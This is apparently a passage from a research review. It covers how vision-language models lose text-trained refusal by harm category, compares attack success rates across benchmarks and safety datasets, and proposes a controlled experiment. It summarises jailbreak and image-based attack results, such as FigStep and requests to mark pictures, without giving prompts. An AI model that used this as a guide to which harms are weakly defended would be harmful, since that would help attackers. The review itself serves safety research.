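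Turning a language model into a multimodal model can still make it less safe. Peng and colleagues compared models before and after this step on 630 harmful requests in plain text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of them, while three unified models built on it did so for 9.7% (Show-o2), 25.7% (Tar-7B) and 46.3% (Bagel). These increases are a direct measure of refusal loss, though only for requests without a picture, and the study doesn't break them down by harm.

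Show-o2 explicitly refused 51.9% of these requests and its backbone only 27.3%, yet Show-o2 was five times as likely to give an unsafe answer. The backbone must have answered most of the requests harmlessly without declining them.

Bagel's loss of refusal is visible in the first word of its responses. Qwen2.5-7B put 94.2% of its probability on openings typical of a safe response, compared with 17.3% for Tar-7B and about 0.002% for Bagel. Peng and colleagues note that unified models generally receive no further safety training after unification. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an ordinary VLM from the same family, did receive safety training and gave unsafe answers to only 1.0% of the text requests. A large loss on text is therefore avoidable, and its size seems to depend heavily on how developers train the multimodal model.

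### Self-harm and illegal activity across the tests

The next table sorts the recent results by harm. It includes the MM-SafetyBench scores for Qwen3-VL-8B because they are among the few for a VLM released in late 2025. The tests disagree on any harm that has entries under both "strong" and "weak". All the entries are levels.

| Harm | Strong | Middling | Weak | Do the tests agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
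| Self-harm | *DUAL-Bench*: among the two most refused | Bagel's answers: 57.1% safe | Bagel's images: 20.0% safe | No, text and images differ |
| Illegal activity | Qwen3-VL-8B: 3.1% ASR, lowest of six | Bagel's images: 63.3% safe | Lee, Cho and colleagues: among the weakest; Bagel's answers: 6.7% safe | No |
| Sexual content | Lee, Cho and colleagues: among the strongest | Bagel's images: 46.7% safe | Qwen3-VL-8B: 22.0% ASR, highest of six; Bagel's answers: 20.0% safe | No |
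| Violence | *DUAL-Bench*: refused more than average | Bagel's answers: 46.7% safe; Bagel's images: 73.3% safe | Lee, Cho and colleagues: one subcategory weak in images | Partly |
| Privacy | Bagel's images of public figures: 90.0% safe | Bagel's answers on financial privacy: 40.0% safe | *DUAL-Bench*: among the least refused; Bagel's answers on identity documents: 31.6% safe | No, it depends on the kind of privacy |

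*MCBench* is missing from the table because its scores measure recognition. A high score there would not mean that a model refuses.

For text answers, self-harm still looks better protected than most harms. It is one of the two categories that models are most reluctant even to describe. Bagel, which has lost most of its refusals, handled self-harm far better than illegal activity, though it did better still on several other harms, including dangerous behaviour and the privacy of public figures. Self-harm loses this advantage when the output is an image. Bagel made a harmful picture for 24 of 30 self-harm requests and did no worse on any other kind of harm.

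The results for illegal activity are less consistent. Bagel's result fits the older pattern, as does the weakness of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and OmniGen2 on illicit content, but Qwen3-VL-8B's results on both the original and revised MM-SafetyBench strongly contradict it. The wording of the requests may explain part of the difference. In MM-SafetyBench, the request for help with a crime is fairly blunt once the model has read the picture, while Lee, Cho and colleagues hide the purpose behind an innocent task. Wording can't explain all of it, because Bagel also failed on openly harmful questions. Bagel and Qwen3-VL also had very different safety training, and a developer that trains specifically against illegal activity could move it from the least refused category to the most refused.

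The disagreement over sexual content could have a similar cause. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 run behind their companies' filters, which can detect nudity fairly easily. Researchers who download Qwen3-VL or Bagel normally test the model without a filter. That would explain why the commercial systems do well and the open models do badly, though the good average also includes OmniGen2, which is open. Separate scores for the three models, with and without their filters, would show whether this explanation is right.

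## How much text safety training did each harm receive in the backbone?

The amount of text safety training each harm received isn't public for Vicuna or Llama-2-Chat, the two backbones used in the clearest per-harm comparisons. Vicuna's developers never released its exact training data. Meta described the harms that Llama-2-Chat's safety training covered, but not how many examples each one received. Researchers can count examples in open safety datasets, and some of these cover harms very unevenly. BeaverTails, for instance, has about 14 financial crime labels for every self-harm label. But BeaverTails is not part of the documented training of either backbone, so its counts are at most weak evidence of how their training was distributed across harms.

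### Vicuna's second-hand refusals

Vicuna is a Llama model tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted to ShareGPT. Its developers described no separate safety dataset, so Vicuna probably learned most of its refusals by imitating ChatGPT's. *Tulu 3* (2024) notes that later work has mostly relied on a community reproduction of the ShareGPT data. Counting the refusals for each harm in that copy would give only a rough estimate of how much safety training Vicuna received on it.

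The number of refusals for each harm would have depended on what people asked ChatGPT and then chose to post. Few people would publish a conversation about their own self-harm, so such examples may well have been rare. Yet of the five harms that Li, Guo and colleagues tested, Vicuna handled self-harm best.

Researchers disagree about how well these inherited refusals work. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested four models on ten harmful prompts from each of 14 categories and found Vicuna-7B about as safe as GPT-3.5-turbo. In *Llama 2*, Meta used roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, including 623 multi-turn conversations, and found Vicuna less safe than ChatGPT. Meta's prompts were probably harder, and it tested larger versions of Vicuna. Refusals on some topics may also have been weak from the start, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues suspected for politics and professional advice.

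### What Meta disclosed about Llama-2-Chat

Meta told its annotators to write prompts in three broad risk categories:

- **Illicit and criminal activities**, such as terrorism, theft and human trafficking.
- **Hateful and harmful activities**, such as defamation, self-harm, eating disorders and discrimination.
- **Unqualified advice** on medical, financial or legal matters.

The annotators also varied the style of attack, using false premises, misspellings, metaphors, role play and languages other than English. Self-harm shares a category with defamation, so even a count for each category would not show how much self-harm training the model received. The examples for the three categories don't include privacy or sexual content, though Meta's red teams tested both.

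Meta collected 27,540 written demonstrations for all purposes, of which only a few thousand concerned safety. It then switched to training on human preferences, and one experiment used about 100,000 safety samples and 900,000 helpfulness samples. Meta also trained its safety scoring model on 43,966 comparisons released by Anthropic. It reports its own preference data by weekly batch, not by harm. The company probably has more detailed figures, since it analysed how its red-team conversations were distributed across risk areas and used some of those conversations for training.

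The paper charts how often Llama-2-Chat broke the safety rules in each risk category. The rates were low in every category and highest for unqualified advice, partly because the model sometimes left out a disclaimer. These rates measure the result of training, so they don't show how much training each category received.

The Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma chat models have public weights, but the safety data used to train them has not been released. We therefore can't compare Qwen3-VL's strong results on illegal activity and weaker results on sexual content with Qwen3's safety training examples.

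### What the open datasets contain

For BeaverTails, Ji, Liu and colleagues had a small model, Alpaca-7B, answer provocative prompts, mostly from a red-teaming collection by Anthropic. Crowdworkers then marked each question-and-answer pair as safe or as harmful in one or more of the 14 categories. *SafeSteer* (2025) lists the resulting counts.

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built a newer collection, WildGuardMix, by having GPT-4 write harmful requests on chosen topics and rewriting some of them as jailbreaks. The table compares the two datasets, with BeaverTails' training and test parts combined. The BeaverTails percentages are shares of harmful pairs, while the WildGuardMix percentages are shares of harmful synthetic training items.

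| Harm | BeaverTails labels | Share | WildGuardMix items | Share | Jailbreaks among these items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 88,589 | 47.9% | 2,901 | 6.7% | 27% |
| Financial crime, or fraud and illegal activity | 32,159 | 17.4% | 2,280 | 5.3% | 49% |
| Hate speech | 30,100 | 16.3% | 3,020 | 7.0% | 35% |
| Privacy of individuals | 16,517 | 8.9% | 2,535 | 5.9% | 60% |
| Sexual content | 7,617 | 4.1% | 2,156 | 5.0% | 21% |
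| Animal abuse | 3,920 | 2.1% | No class | – | – |
| Self-harm | 2,256 | 1.2% | No class | – | – |
| Mental health and over-reliance on AI | No class | – | 1,813 | 4.2% | 32% |

In BeaverTails, violence has 39 times as many labels as self-harm, and privacy has seven times as many. In WildGuardMix, the largest class among the harms in the table has less than twice as many items as the smallest. A dataset's balance depends heavily on how its makers obtained the prompts. Anthropic's collection contains whatever its human testers thought to try, whereas Rao and colleagues worked from a list of topics.

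The imbalance is also a reason to doubt Beaver-dam-7B's judgments of self-harm in the matching-picture tests. Beaver-dam-7B is a moderation model from the BeaverTails project, so it may have learned from few harmful answers about self-harm and may miss more of them.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) label 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with 19 harms in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, but self-harm isn't one of them. The closest categories are physical harm and psychological harm. Financial offences are spread over economic crime, white-collar crime and cybercrime. The researchers generated prompts separately for each harm, starting from 30 examples each, but show the resulting shares only in a chart. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses BeaverTails' 14 categories and takes most of its prompts from the same sources, so it may well have a similar imbalance.

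### The safety part of an open recipe

BeaverTails and WildGuardMix are collections that a developer may or may not use. Tulu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a complete recipe with public data for every stage. It starts from a Llama 3.1 base model, which Meta had not yet trained as an assistant, and its supervised stage draws on 939,344 prompts. About 12% of these concern safety or other reasons to decline:

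| Source | Prompts |
|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 |
| CoCoNot | 10,983 |

The final mixture is slightly smaller. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) counts 110,800 safety rows out of 866,138.

Many of these rows don't teach a model to refuse harmful requests. About 43% of the synthetic training items in WildGuardMix are harmless, and some of those are written to look dangerous so that a model learns not to refuse them. CoCoNot includes requests that a model should decline because they are incomplete or beyond its abilities. The Tulu team also kept only WildGuardMix's prompts and used GPT-4o to write new answers.

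The WildGuardMix shares in the earlier table can't be used as Tulu 3's shares either, because Tulu 3 uses only part of WildGuardMix, and that part makes up less than half of its safety prompts. Getting a figure for each harm would require sorting all 110,800 rows by harm, which a classifier could manage since the rows are public.

### Why example counts are a poor measure of training strength

More safety data helps when everything else stays the same. Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 with between 0% and 100% of its safety samples, and the average safety score rose as the share grew. But that experiment combined all harms and used data from one source. The amount of safety data is a much less reliable guide when comparing different harms or datasets.

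Repetition inflates some counts. BeaverTails has 333,963 labelled pairs, but only 99,734 are distinct, because several people labelled each pair. These distinct pairs use 16,851 prompts. If self-harm pairs were labelled as often as the average pair, their 2,256 labels come from about 675 distinct pairs.

BeaverTails also assigns harm categories only to harmful answers. If Alpaca-7B answered a question about suicide safely, the annotators marked the pair as safe and gave it no harm category. The low count for self-harm could therefore mean that few prompts were about self-harm, or that Alpaca-7B handled those prompts relatively well.

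Many pairs have several labels. The roughly 185,000 harmful pairs in BeaverTails have about 312,000 labels, an average of 1.7 each. The BeaverTails violence category includes aiding crime and teaching criminal methods, so an answer about robbing a shop could count as both violence and financial crime. Training on pairs with either label may strengthen refusal for both harms. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55.

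Examples also differ in what a model can learn from them. Unlike a demonstration, a preference pair only ranks two answers. Just 18% of Meta's safety comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47% of them, and both were unsafe in 35%.

The difficulty of the examples also varies by harm. In WildGuardMix, jailbreaks make up 60% of the items on individual privacy but only 21% of those on sexual content. The two harms have similar totals, but a model trained on this data would get more than three times as many jailbreaks about privacy as about sexual content.

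Some datasets have stricter rules for certain harms than for others. BeaverTails' annotators had to label private information about a person unsafe even if the user claimed to be a relative, because the model can't know who the user's family is. The rules for animal abuse, however, made an exception for pest control. A privacy example may therefore teach a broader refusal than an animal-abuse example. Meta likewise used different answer templates for different risk categories when it generated safer answers for training. For misinformation, it instructed the model to refute the false claim and add evidence.

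A model can also learn to refuse without any dedicated safety data. When the Tulu team removed all three safety sets, the 8B model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, so much of its measured safety did not depend on them. The remaining safety could come partly from ordinary chat data, which includes 100,000 prompts from real conversations with GPT-4, and partly from the base model. Meta observed that models whose pretraining text had been filtered less aggressively needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. If ordinary text already pairs mentions of suicide with offers of help, self-harm may need fewer dedicated examples than fraud does. Nobody has measured this for the backbones discussed here.

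More safety examples don't reliably produce a safer model. The safety score of Tulu 3's 8B model fell from 93.1 after supervised training to 87.2 after preference training, which drew on up to 63,695 safety prompts. The other preference data may have made the model more willing to answer. Ji, Hong and colleagues trained three Alpaca models on BeaverTails and, separately, on PKU-SafeRLHF. BeaverTails has more than twice as many comparisons, but PKU-SafeRLHF improved harmlessness more in all three models. For Alpaca2, the trained version beat the original on harmlessness 63.8% of the time with BeaverTails and 94.0% with PKU-SafeRLHF.

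### Which backbones allow a real test

A real test would compare each harm's refusal loss with how many text safety training examples the same backbone received for that harm. A proxy replaces these missing counts with counts from another dataset and assumes the two are similar.

| Backbone | VLMs built on it | What is public about its safety training | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | LLaVA-1.5 | Type of data, but not the exact set | Proxy |
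| Llama-2-Chat | MiniGPT-v2, MiniGPT-4 | Broad risk categories and totals | Proxy |
| Qwen chat models | Qwen-VL series | Weights, but not the safety data | Proxy |
| Tulu 2 | Tulu-2-VL | Text safety data that researchers added later | Partial test |
| Tulu 3 | None in the per-harm comparisons | Every training row | Real test, after sorting by harm |

BeaverTails is loosely connected to Llama-2-Chat. Its prompts come largely from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and Meta trained its safety scoring model partly on another Anthropic dataset. This makes BeaverTails a less arbitrary proxy for Llama-2-Chat's safety training data, but Meta also used a larger dataset of its own, whose balance across harms is unknown.

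Lee, Kim and colleagues used Tulu 2 for one experiment because it had received only supervised training, whereas Llama-2-Chat's built-in preference training would have obscured the effect of their own. After turning Tulu 2 into a VLM, they trained it on the text-only Safe RLHF data. The average attack success rate fell from 64.7% to 40.9% on text requests, but only from 95.4% to 90.8% on requests with pictures. This is a controlled test of adding known text data, but the data was added after visual instruction tuning, not during the backbone's training. The results also combine all harms.

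With Tulu 3, researchers could vary the backbone's training. For example, they could remove half of the self-harm examples, keep everything else the same, add vision and then measure refusal for each harm. The supervised stage for the 8B model took six hours on 32 GPUs, so training several versions would be practical. They would need to train each version more than once, because *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that models trained on identical safety data can still fail on different jailbreaks.

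## Does refusal loss follow the amount of text safety training?

The evidence doesn't show that refusal loss follows the amount of text safety training. No study appears to have varied the amount of that training for one kind of harm, added vision, and then measured refusal. Indirect tests have given conflicting results, partly because training could either increase or reduce the loss.

### More margin, or more to lose?

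Heavy safety training on a type of harm might protect refusals when vision is added. Such training pushes the chance of a harmful answer far below the point where a model starts failing to refuse, so the model could keep refusing despite much of the damage from vision. But heavily trained harms might also lose the most refusal, because vision could undo part of the training's effect, and that effect is largest for those harms.

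As an invented example, suppose that a model without safety training has log-odds of 2 for a harmful answer on each of two harms, which is an ASR of 88.1%. Safety training then lowers the log-odds by 8 for one harm and by 5 for the other.

| What vision does | Heavily trained harm, ASR | Lightly trained harm, ASR | Rise in points (heavy / light) | Rise in log-odds (heavy / light) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
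| Adds 4 to the log-odds of both | 0.2% → 11.9% | 4.7% → 73.1% | 11.7 / 68.4 | 4 / 4 |
| Undoes three quarters of the training | 0.2% → 50.0% | 4.7% → 67.9% | 49.8 / 63.2 | 6 / 3.75 |
| Undoes all of the training | 0.2% → 88.1% | 4.7% → 88.1% | 87.8 / 83.3 | 8 / 5 |

Percentage points are a poor guide here because they also depend on each harm's starting rate. The lightly trained harm rises by more points whether vision adds a fixed amount or undoes three quarters of the training.

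The log-odds of attack success distinguish the predictions better. If training only provides a margin, the log-odds should rise equally for both harms, or less for the heavily trained one if training also makes refusal more robust. If heavily trained harms have more refusal to lose, their log-odds should rise more. The final ASR also helps, because if adding vision undid all the safety training, a harm's ASR in the VLM would not depend on how much training it had received.

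### Equal scores in the backbone, unequal losses

Llama-2-Chat scored between 0% and 0.67% in all five categories that Li and colleagues tested. MiniGPT-v2, which is built on Llama-2-Chat, reached 27.33% on self-harm and 60.67% on financial crime with matching pictures. The backbone's measured refusal therefore doesn't predict how much refusal is lost.

Differences in how firmly the backbone language model refuses each type of harm could still explain the differences in refusal loss, because scores near zero can hide them. MiniGPT-v2's answers to text-only requests suggest such differences. Without a picture, it gave harmful answers to none of the self-harm requests, 7.3% of those on animal abuse, 8.7% on privacy, 12.0% on financial crime and 15.3% on violence. Self-harm and animal abuse also had the lowest rates when a picture was present. This is consistent with the backbone refusing those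 two harms more firmly, but tuning could also have weakened some refusals more than others.

Even if Llama-2-Chat had hidden margins, its safety training may not have caused them. With matching pictures, MiniGPT-v2 does worst on financial crime and best on self-harm, and its full order of categories is the same as Gemini Pro's on plain text. Vicuna's order on plain text is also the same, except that privacy and violence tie. Three companies or groups trained these models in different ways. They may all have given the most attention to self-harm and the least to financial crime, but it is at least as likely that the self-harm requests in this test were easier to recognise as harmful.

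Experiments on text models show that safety training can leave some safe answers easier to undo than others. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) gave a model safety training, tuned it on another task, and counted how often its answer to each safety example turned harmful. They repeated this with three different tasks and with 0%, 10% and 20% harmful data in the later tuning, and the answers to many of the same examples turned harmful each time. When they slightly disturbed the weights of the safety-trained model, its error also rose faster on the examples whose answers tended to turn harmful. The weakness was therefore present before the later tuning, although the model had learned to answer those examples safely.

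Chen and colleagues also describe the vulnerable examples as underrepresented in the safety data. They define an example as vulnerable if the model forgot it at least once, so the vulnerable group is smaller because the model forgot only a minority of examples. They did not sort the examples by harm, so their result can't show that rare harms are more fragile and doesn't directly support the margin prediction.

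A margin could also shrink without the model getting worse at recognising harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 text models, each tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points. A simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal states could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones without being refitted. The connection between recognising harm and refusing had weakened.

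Researchers could measure how strongly a model links each type of harm to refusal before adding vision. Peng and colleagues did something similar when they compared the probability that different models gave to the opening words of a safe response. That probability can vary between harms even when the model refuses every request in a test. Nobody seems to have published it for each type of harm for Llama-2-Chat or Vicuna.

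### Strong and weak defences

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) found that, on the version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama-2-Chat, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 5.14% to 76.86% on seven well-defended topics and from 67.33% to 96.00% on three weakly defended ones. Because the two groups started with clearly different levels of refusal, their losses can also be compared in log-odds, which rose by 4.1 on the well-defended topics and 2.5 on the others. The well-defended topics lost more refusal in both percentage points and log-odds, but they still had the lower ASR afterwards.

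This favours the idea that topics covered well in text safety training have more refusal to lose, but only if training is why the strong topics were strong. The evidence for that is the text score itself. Using the same score to sort the topics and to calculate the loss also biases the comparison slightly, because any topic that scored low by luck would seem to have lost more.

A different change of format produced an even clearer case. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of harmful requests about the same picture. One request in each pair asked the VLM to answer in words, and the other asked it to mark the relevant person or object with a point or a box. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B refused one set of these, requests for help harming people, robots or property.

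| Target | Requests | Refusal, answer in words (%) | Refusal, mark the picture (%) | Rise in log-odds of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36 | 91.7 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Robots | 78 | 28.2 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Property | 50 | 40.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |

The model refused to help harm people far more often than it refused to help harm robots or property when it had to answer in words, but this difference disappeared when it had to mark the picture. The result resembles the row of the invented table in which vision undoes all the training, and it shows that a strong defence in one output format can give almost no protection in another. However, it rests on only 36 requests about people, and it concerns a new form of output rather than the step from a text model to a VLM.

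Whole backbones can be compared in the same way, since Llama-2-Chat received extensive safety training, while Vicuna mostly learned its refusals from ChatGPT's answers. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) tested both backbones, and VLMs built on them, on 200 unsafe questions without pictures. The share of questions the models did not refuse rose from 9.5% in Vicuna-7B to 26.5% in LLaVA-1.5, and from 3.0% in Llama-2-Chat to 16.5% in MiniGPT-v2. In log-odds, the increase was 1.2 for Vicuna and 1.9 for Llama-2-Chat.

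However, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 also had different visual training, and Llama-2-Chat's starting score is based on only six answers. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the backbone with more safety training had more refusal to lose.

### Do published dataset shares match the order?

Llama-2-Chat's training counts are not available, so the closest available substitute is BeaverTails, whose labels are heavily concentrated on violence and financial crime. The next table ranks the five harms by their number of labels and by how many points of refusal each VLM lost on each harm. A rank of 1 means the most labels or the largest loss.

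| Harm | BeaverTails labels | Loss, MiniGPT-v2 | Loss, MiniGPT-4 | Loss, LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Financial crime | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Animal abuse | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Self-harm | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Rank correlation with labels | – | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The correlations are positive, so harms with more labels tended to lose more refusal, which is the opposite of what the margin prediction implies. But with only five harms, a correlation of 0.7 or higher would occur by chance about 12% of the time. For LLaVA-1.5, the correlation falls to 0.1 when refusal loss is measured in log-odds instead of percentage points.

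WildGuardMix gives the opposite result. It has separate classes for only three of the five harms, with the most examples on violence, then privacy, then fraud and illegal activity. MiniGPT-v2 lost the least refusal on violence, more on privacy, and the most on fraud and illegal activity. This fits the margin prediction, but three items would fall in that order by chance one time in six. Neither dataset is known to have been used to train these backbones, and the conclusion reverses depending on which one is used.

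Even a strong correlation between refusal loss and the number of BeaverTails labels per category would be hard to interpret. The labels mark harmful answers from a weakly trained model, so a category may have many labels because models easily give harmful answers about it. The same weakness could make a VLM fail on that category. Label counts and refusal loss would then rise together even if training on those labels had no effect.

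In a study published by OpenAI, Yuan and colleagues evaluated models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. More than half concerned illicit wrongdoing, a category that includes cybersecurity and biological risks. These prompts were used for evaluation, and the training mix may be quite different. If it was similar, illicit requests would be the most heavily trained kind, yet Lee, Cho and colleagues found that GPT-5 is weak on disguised illicit requests.

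The idea that uneven safety data causes uneven losses is older than most of this research. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tuned Llama-2-Chat on LLaVA's visual instruction data and tested it on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories. GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness score to 18.8% of the answers, up from 0% before the tuning. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the more vulnerable categories. Qi and colleagues suggested that the safety data might cover some categories better than others, or that the imbalance might come from the pre-training text, but they did not test either explanation.

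Their other results make it less likely that vision itself causes the pattern. The same four categories were also vulnerable when they tuned Meta's Llama-2-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on two ordinary text datasets. A quirk in one company's safety data couldn't easily explain the pattern, since it appears in both companies' models. Meta and OpenAI might have neglected the same harms, or the requests themselves could differ. An instruction to write campaign material looks much like ordinary office work, so a model tuned to be more helpful may do it. Each category has only 30 instructions, so a score near 19% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points.

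### What happens when researchers add safety data

Lee and colleagues ran the most informative intervention, though they did not break down the results by type of harm. Visual tuning on filtered data had made Llama-2-Chat less safe, so they tried several ways to preserve or restore safety, using Tulu 2 for the experiments with preference data. The table shows average ASR on two text benchmarks and three benchmarks with pictures, and the refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

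| Model | Text ASR (%) | ASR with pictures (%) | Harmless questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, before visual tuning | 10.4 | – | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat, after visual tuning | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| Same, with image safety examples mixed into the tuning | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| Same, with image safety examples after the tuning | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |
| Tulu 2, after visual tuning | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 |
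| Same, then text preference data | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 |
| Same, then image preference data | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 |

Text preference data lowered Tulu 2's ASR by 23.8 points on text but only 4.6 points with pictures. Image preference data lowered it much further on both. If this held for each harm separately, text examples about fraud would protect a VLM against fraud requests with pictures much less than image examples would.

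The change in ASR with pictures is small partly because ASR started at 95.4%, where even a sizeable shift in log-odds moves it only a few points. Text preference data lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer by 0.97 on text and 0.74 with pictures, while image preference data lowered them by 2.0 on text and 4.8 with pictures. About three quarters of the text data's effect therefore carried over to requests with pictures, but ASR there had started so high that the model still failed on most of them. The carry-over was also uneven, and ASR stayed at 91.0% on SIUO, one of the three picture benchmarks.

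The two preference datasets came from different projects, so they may differ in quality and in the harms they cover. The image data also raised the model's refusal rate on the harmless questions from 14.4% to 42.0%, so some of its apparent safety was general caution.

Zong and colleagues found that text safety training carried over less to requests with images. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on a text-only safety dataset mixed with 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's own data. ASR fell from 6.5% to zero on plain harmful text, but only from 87.5% to 85.1%, or 0.2 in log-odds, on harmful instructions about a harmless picture. The harmful content in those instructions was in the text, so training had covered similar content, but the model still complied with most of them when a picture was present.

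That conflicts with the near-perfect score Hu and colleagues achieved with text training alone, on a picture benchmark whose requests were easy to recognise as harmful from their wording. Zong and colleagues used instructions that asked about what the picture showed, which may explain part of the difference. Text safety training therefore seems to help most when a request with a picture reads like a request without one. If some harms are easier to state fully in words, the same number of text examples would protect better against them.

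More data can also improve refusal in ways that an easy test doesn't show. Zong and colleagues varied the number of image safety examples from 100 to 2,000. A small number was enough for LLaVA-1.5 to refuse most plainly worded harmful requests. Larger numbers mainly helped it refuse similar requests that included a phrase pressing it to comply. This is expected if more training widens the model's margin of refusal, since a model that already refuses nearly everything on an easy test can show further improvement only on a harder one.

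In text models, however, more safety data doesn't always help. *DataRx* (2026) describes tuning three models on mathematics problems mixed with different proportions of safety data. A few examples from the Aegis dataset sharply reduced ASR, but larger proportions sometimes raised it again. The paper suggests that the chosen examples covered too few risks, so the model learned narrow patterns. Larger proportions of safe examples from BeaverTails made the models less safe, which the paper attributes to noise or low quality. This is another reason not to treat the number of BeaverTails examples as a measure of protection.

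### Leaving one harm out

Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 image safety examples, drawn either from their full dataset or from a version without privacy examples. The attack success rate on harmful pictures related to privacy fell to zero in both cases. If the amount of training on a harm determined how well a model refused it, the model trained without privacy examples should have refused these pictures less often.

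The model had evidently learned something broader than a list of forbidden topics. But because the score was zero in both cases, we can't tell whether privacy examples would have added a further margin of safety. The model may also have become cautious about sensitive-looking pictures in general. When Zong and colleagues trained it on safety data alone, it answered only 41.6% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, down from 91.2% before the training. The ordinary examples they added in the privacy experiment reduce this problem but don't remove it.

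Shayegani and colleagues ran a hold-out experiment that did leave a gap. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse requests for direct harm, requests to stereotype people in pictures, or both. They also tested it on physical safety, which none of the training covered. The table shows refusal rates for requests to mark something in a picture.

| Harms in the safety training | Direct harm (%) | Social bias (%) | Physical safety (%) |
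|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 15.0 | 4.9 |
| Direct harm only | 93.5 | 73.4 | 82.9 |
| Social bias only | 78.5 | 90.7 | 25.6 |
| Both | 96.5 | 92.8 | 68.9 |

Training on direct harm alone raised refusal of biased requests from 15.0% to 73.4%, three quarters of the gain from training on both. Training on bias alone produced almost four fifths of the full gain on direct harm. In each case, refusal of the omitted harm was 18 to 19 points lower than with training on both. A harm's share of the safety training therefore matters, but much less than whether the model received any safety training.

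The carry-over also depended on the type of harm. Training on direct harm raised refusal on physical safety far more than training on bias did, probably because direct-harm and physical-safety requests both seek help causing injury or damage. Adding bias examples to the direct-harm examples lowered refusal on physical safety from 82.9% to 68.9%. That gap is about three standard errors for 164 requests, but each result comes from a single training run. The added bias data also included many harmless requests that the model was supposed to answer, which may have made it more willing to comply.

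Refusal training carried over far less to a new output format than to a new kind of harm. When Shayegani and colleagues kept only the training refusals given as answers in words, the model refused at most 3.0% of requests to mark a picture in any of the three categories. That version had only 20 refusal examples, yet they raised refusal in words on direct harm from 78.0% to 86.5%. Refusals learned in the marking format carried over well to answers in words. Together with the results of Zong and colleagues on text-only data, this suggests that the form of the safety training may matter more than how much of it covers each harm.

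Experiments on the weights of text models provide similar evidence. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes removing weights linked to harmful answers in one category and then testing the model on another. The researchers excluded examples that belonged to both categories, so overlap couldn't explain the result. They conclude that different types of harm share a mechanism for producing harmful answers, which the paper measures separately from refusal. If refusal is shared in the same way, training a model to refuse one type of harm would strengthen its refusal of others too. Each harm's share of the safety dataset would then be a poor guide to which harms the model refuses most reliably.

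None of these experiments varied how much of the backbone's own text training covered a given harm. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), a study of how to choose safety examples for tuning text models, lists finer harm categories and different mixtures of behaviour as future work.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would give three copies of one open base model the same amount of safety training. One copy would get mostly fraud examples, another mostly self-harm examples, and the third equal numbers of each. Fraud and self-harm would be a good pair because they differ so much in the existing results, and because training on one would probably improve refusal of the other less than it would between two kinds of crime. The examples should be similarly difficult, and each copy should get the same number of harmless requests about each topic, since those teach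 the model when to comply.

Yuan and colleagues used this kind of control to compare two methods of safety training. They trained one model with each method and kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the other data the same. The test here would instead vary only the shares.

Every copy would then receive the same visual tuning. The researchers would test each backbone on text requests, and its VLM on the same requests as text alone, with a blank picture, and with a matching picture. Another set of VLMs with frozen backbones would show how much of the refusal loss depends on changing the backbone's weights. Some requests should be hard enough to refuse that the backbone occasionally complies, because a compliance rate of zero doesn't show how close it is to complying. The probability of a refusal's opening words could serve as a second measure.

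The test would have to be larger than most existing ones. Suppose the backbone's ASR on fraud were 10% after heavy training and 30% after light training, and the VLMs' scores were 40% and 65%. The difference between the two losses would have a margin of error of about 0.8 in log-odds with 150 requests and about 0.4 with 500. Comparing answers request by request could narrow the margin somewhat.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports the spread in harmfulness across five models tuned in the same way, which is another reason to train each copy several times. The answers would also need a coherence check, because *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of tuned models producing incoherent answers that a judge couldn't reliably classify as safe or unsafe.

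Comparing fraud with fraud, and self-harm with self-harm, would remove differences in how hard the two topics are. The margin prediction would be right if heavy training on fraud gave the VLM a lower ASR on fraud than light training did, but the log-odds rose by the same amount in both cases. A larger rise after heavy training would mean that well-trained harms do lose more refusal. If ASR on fraud ended up the same in every VLM, vision would have undone the entire difference in training. If fraud lost more refusal than self-harm in every copy, by about the same amount whatever each topic's share of the training, something other than the amount of text safety training would have to cause the pattern.

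## What else could make some harms lose more refusal than others?

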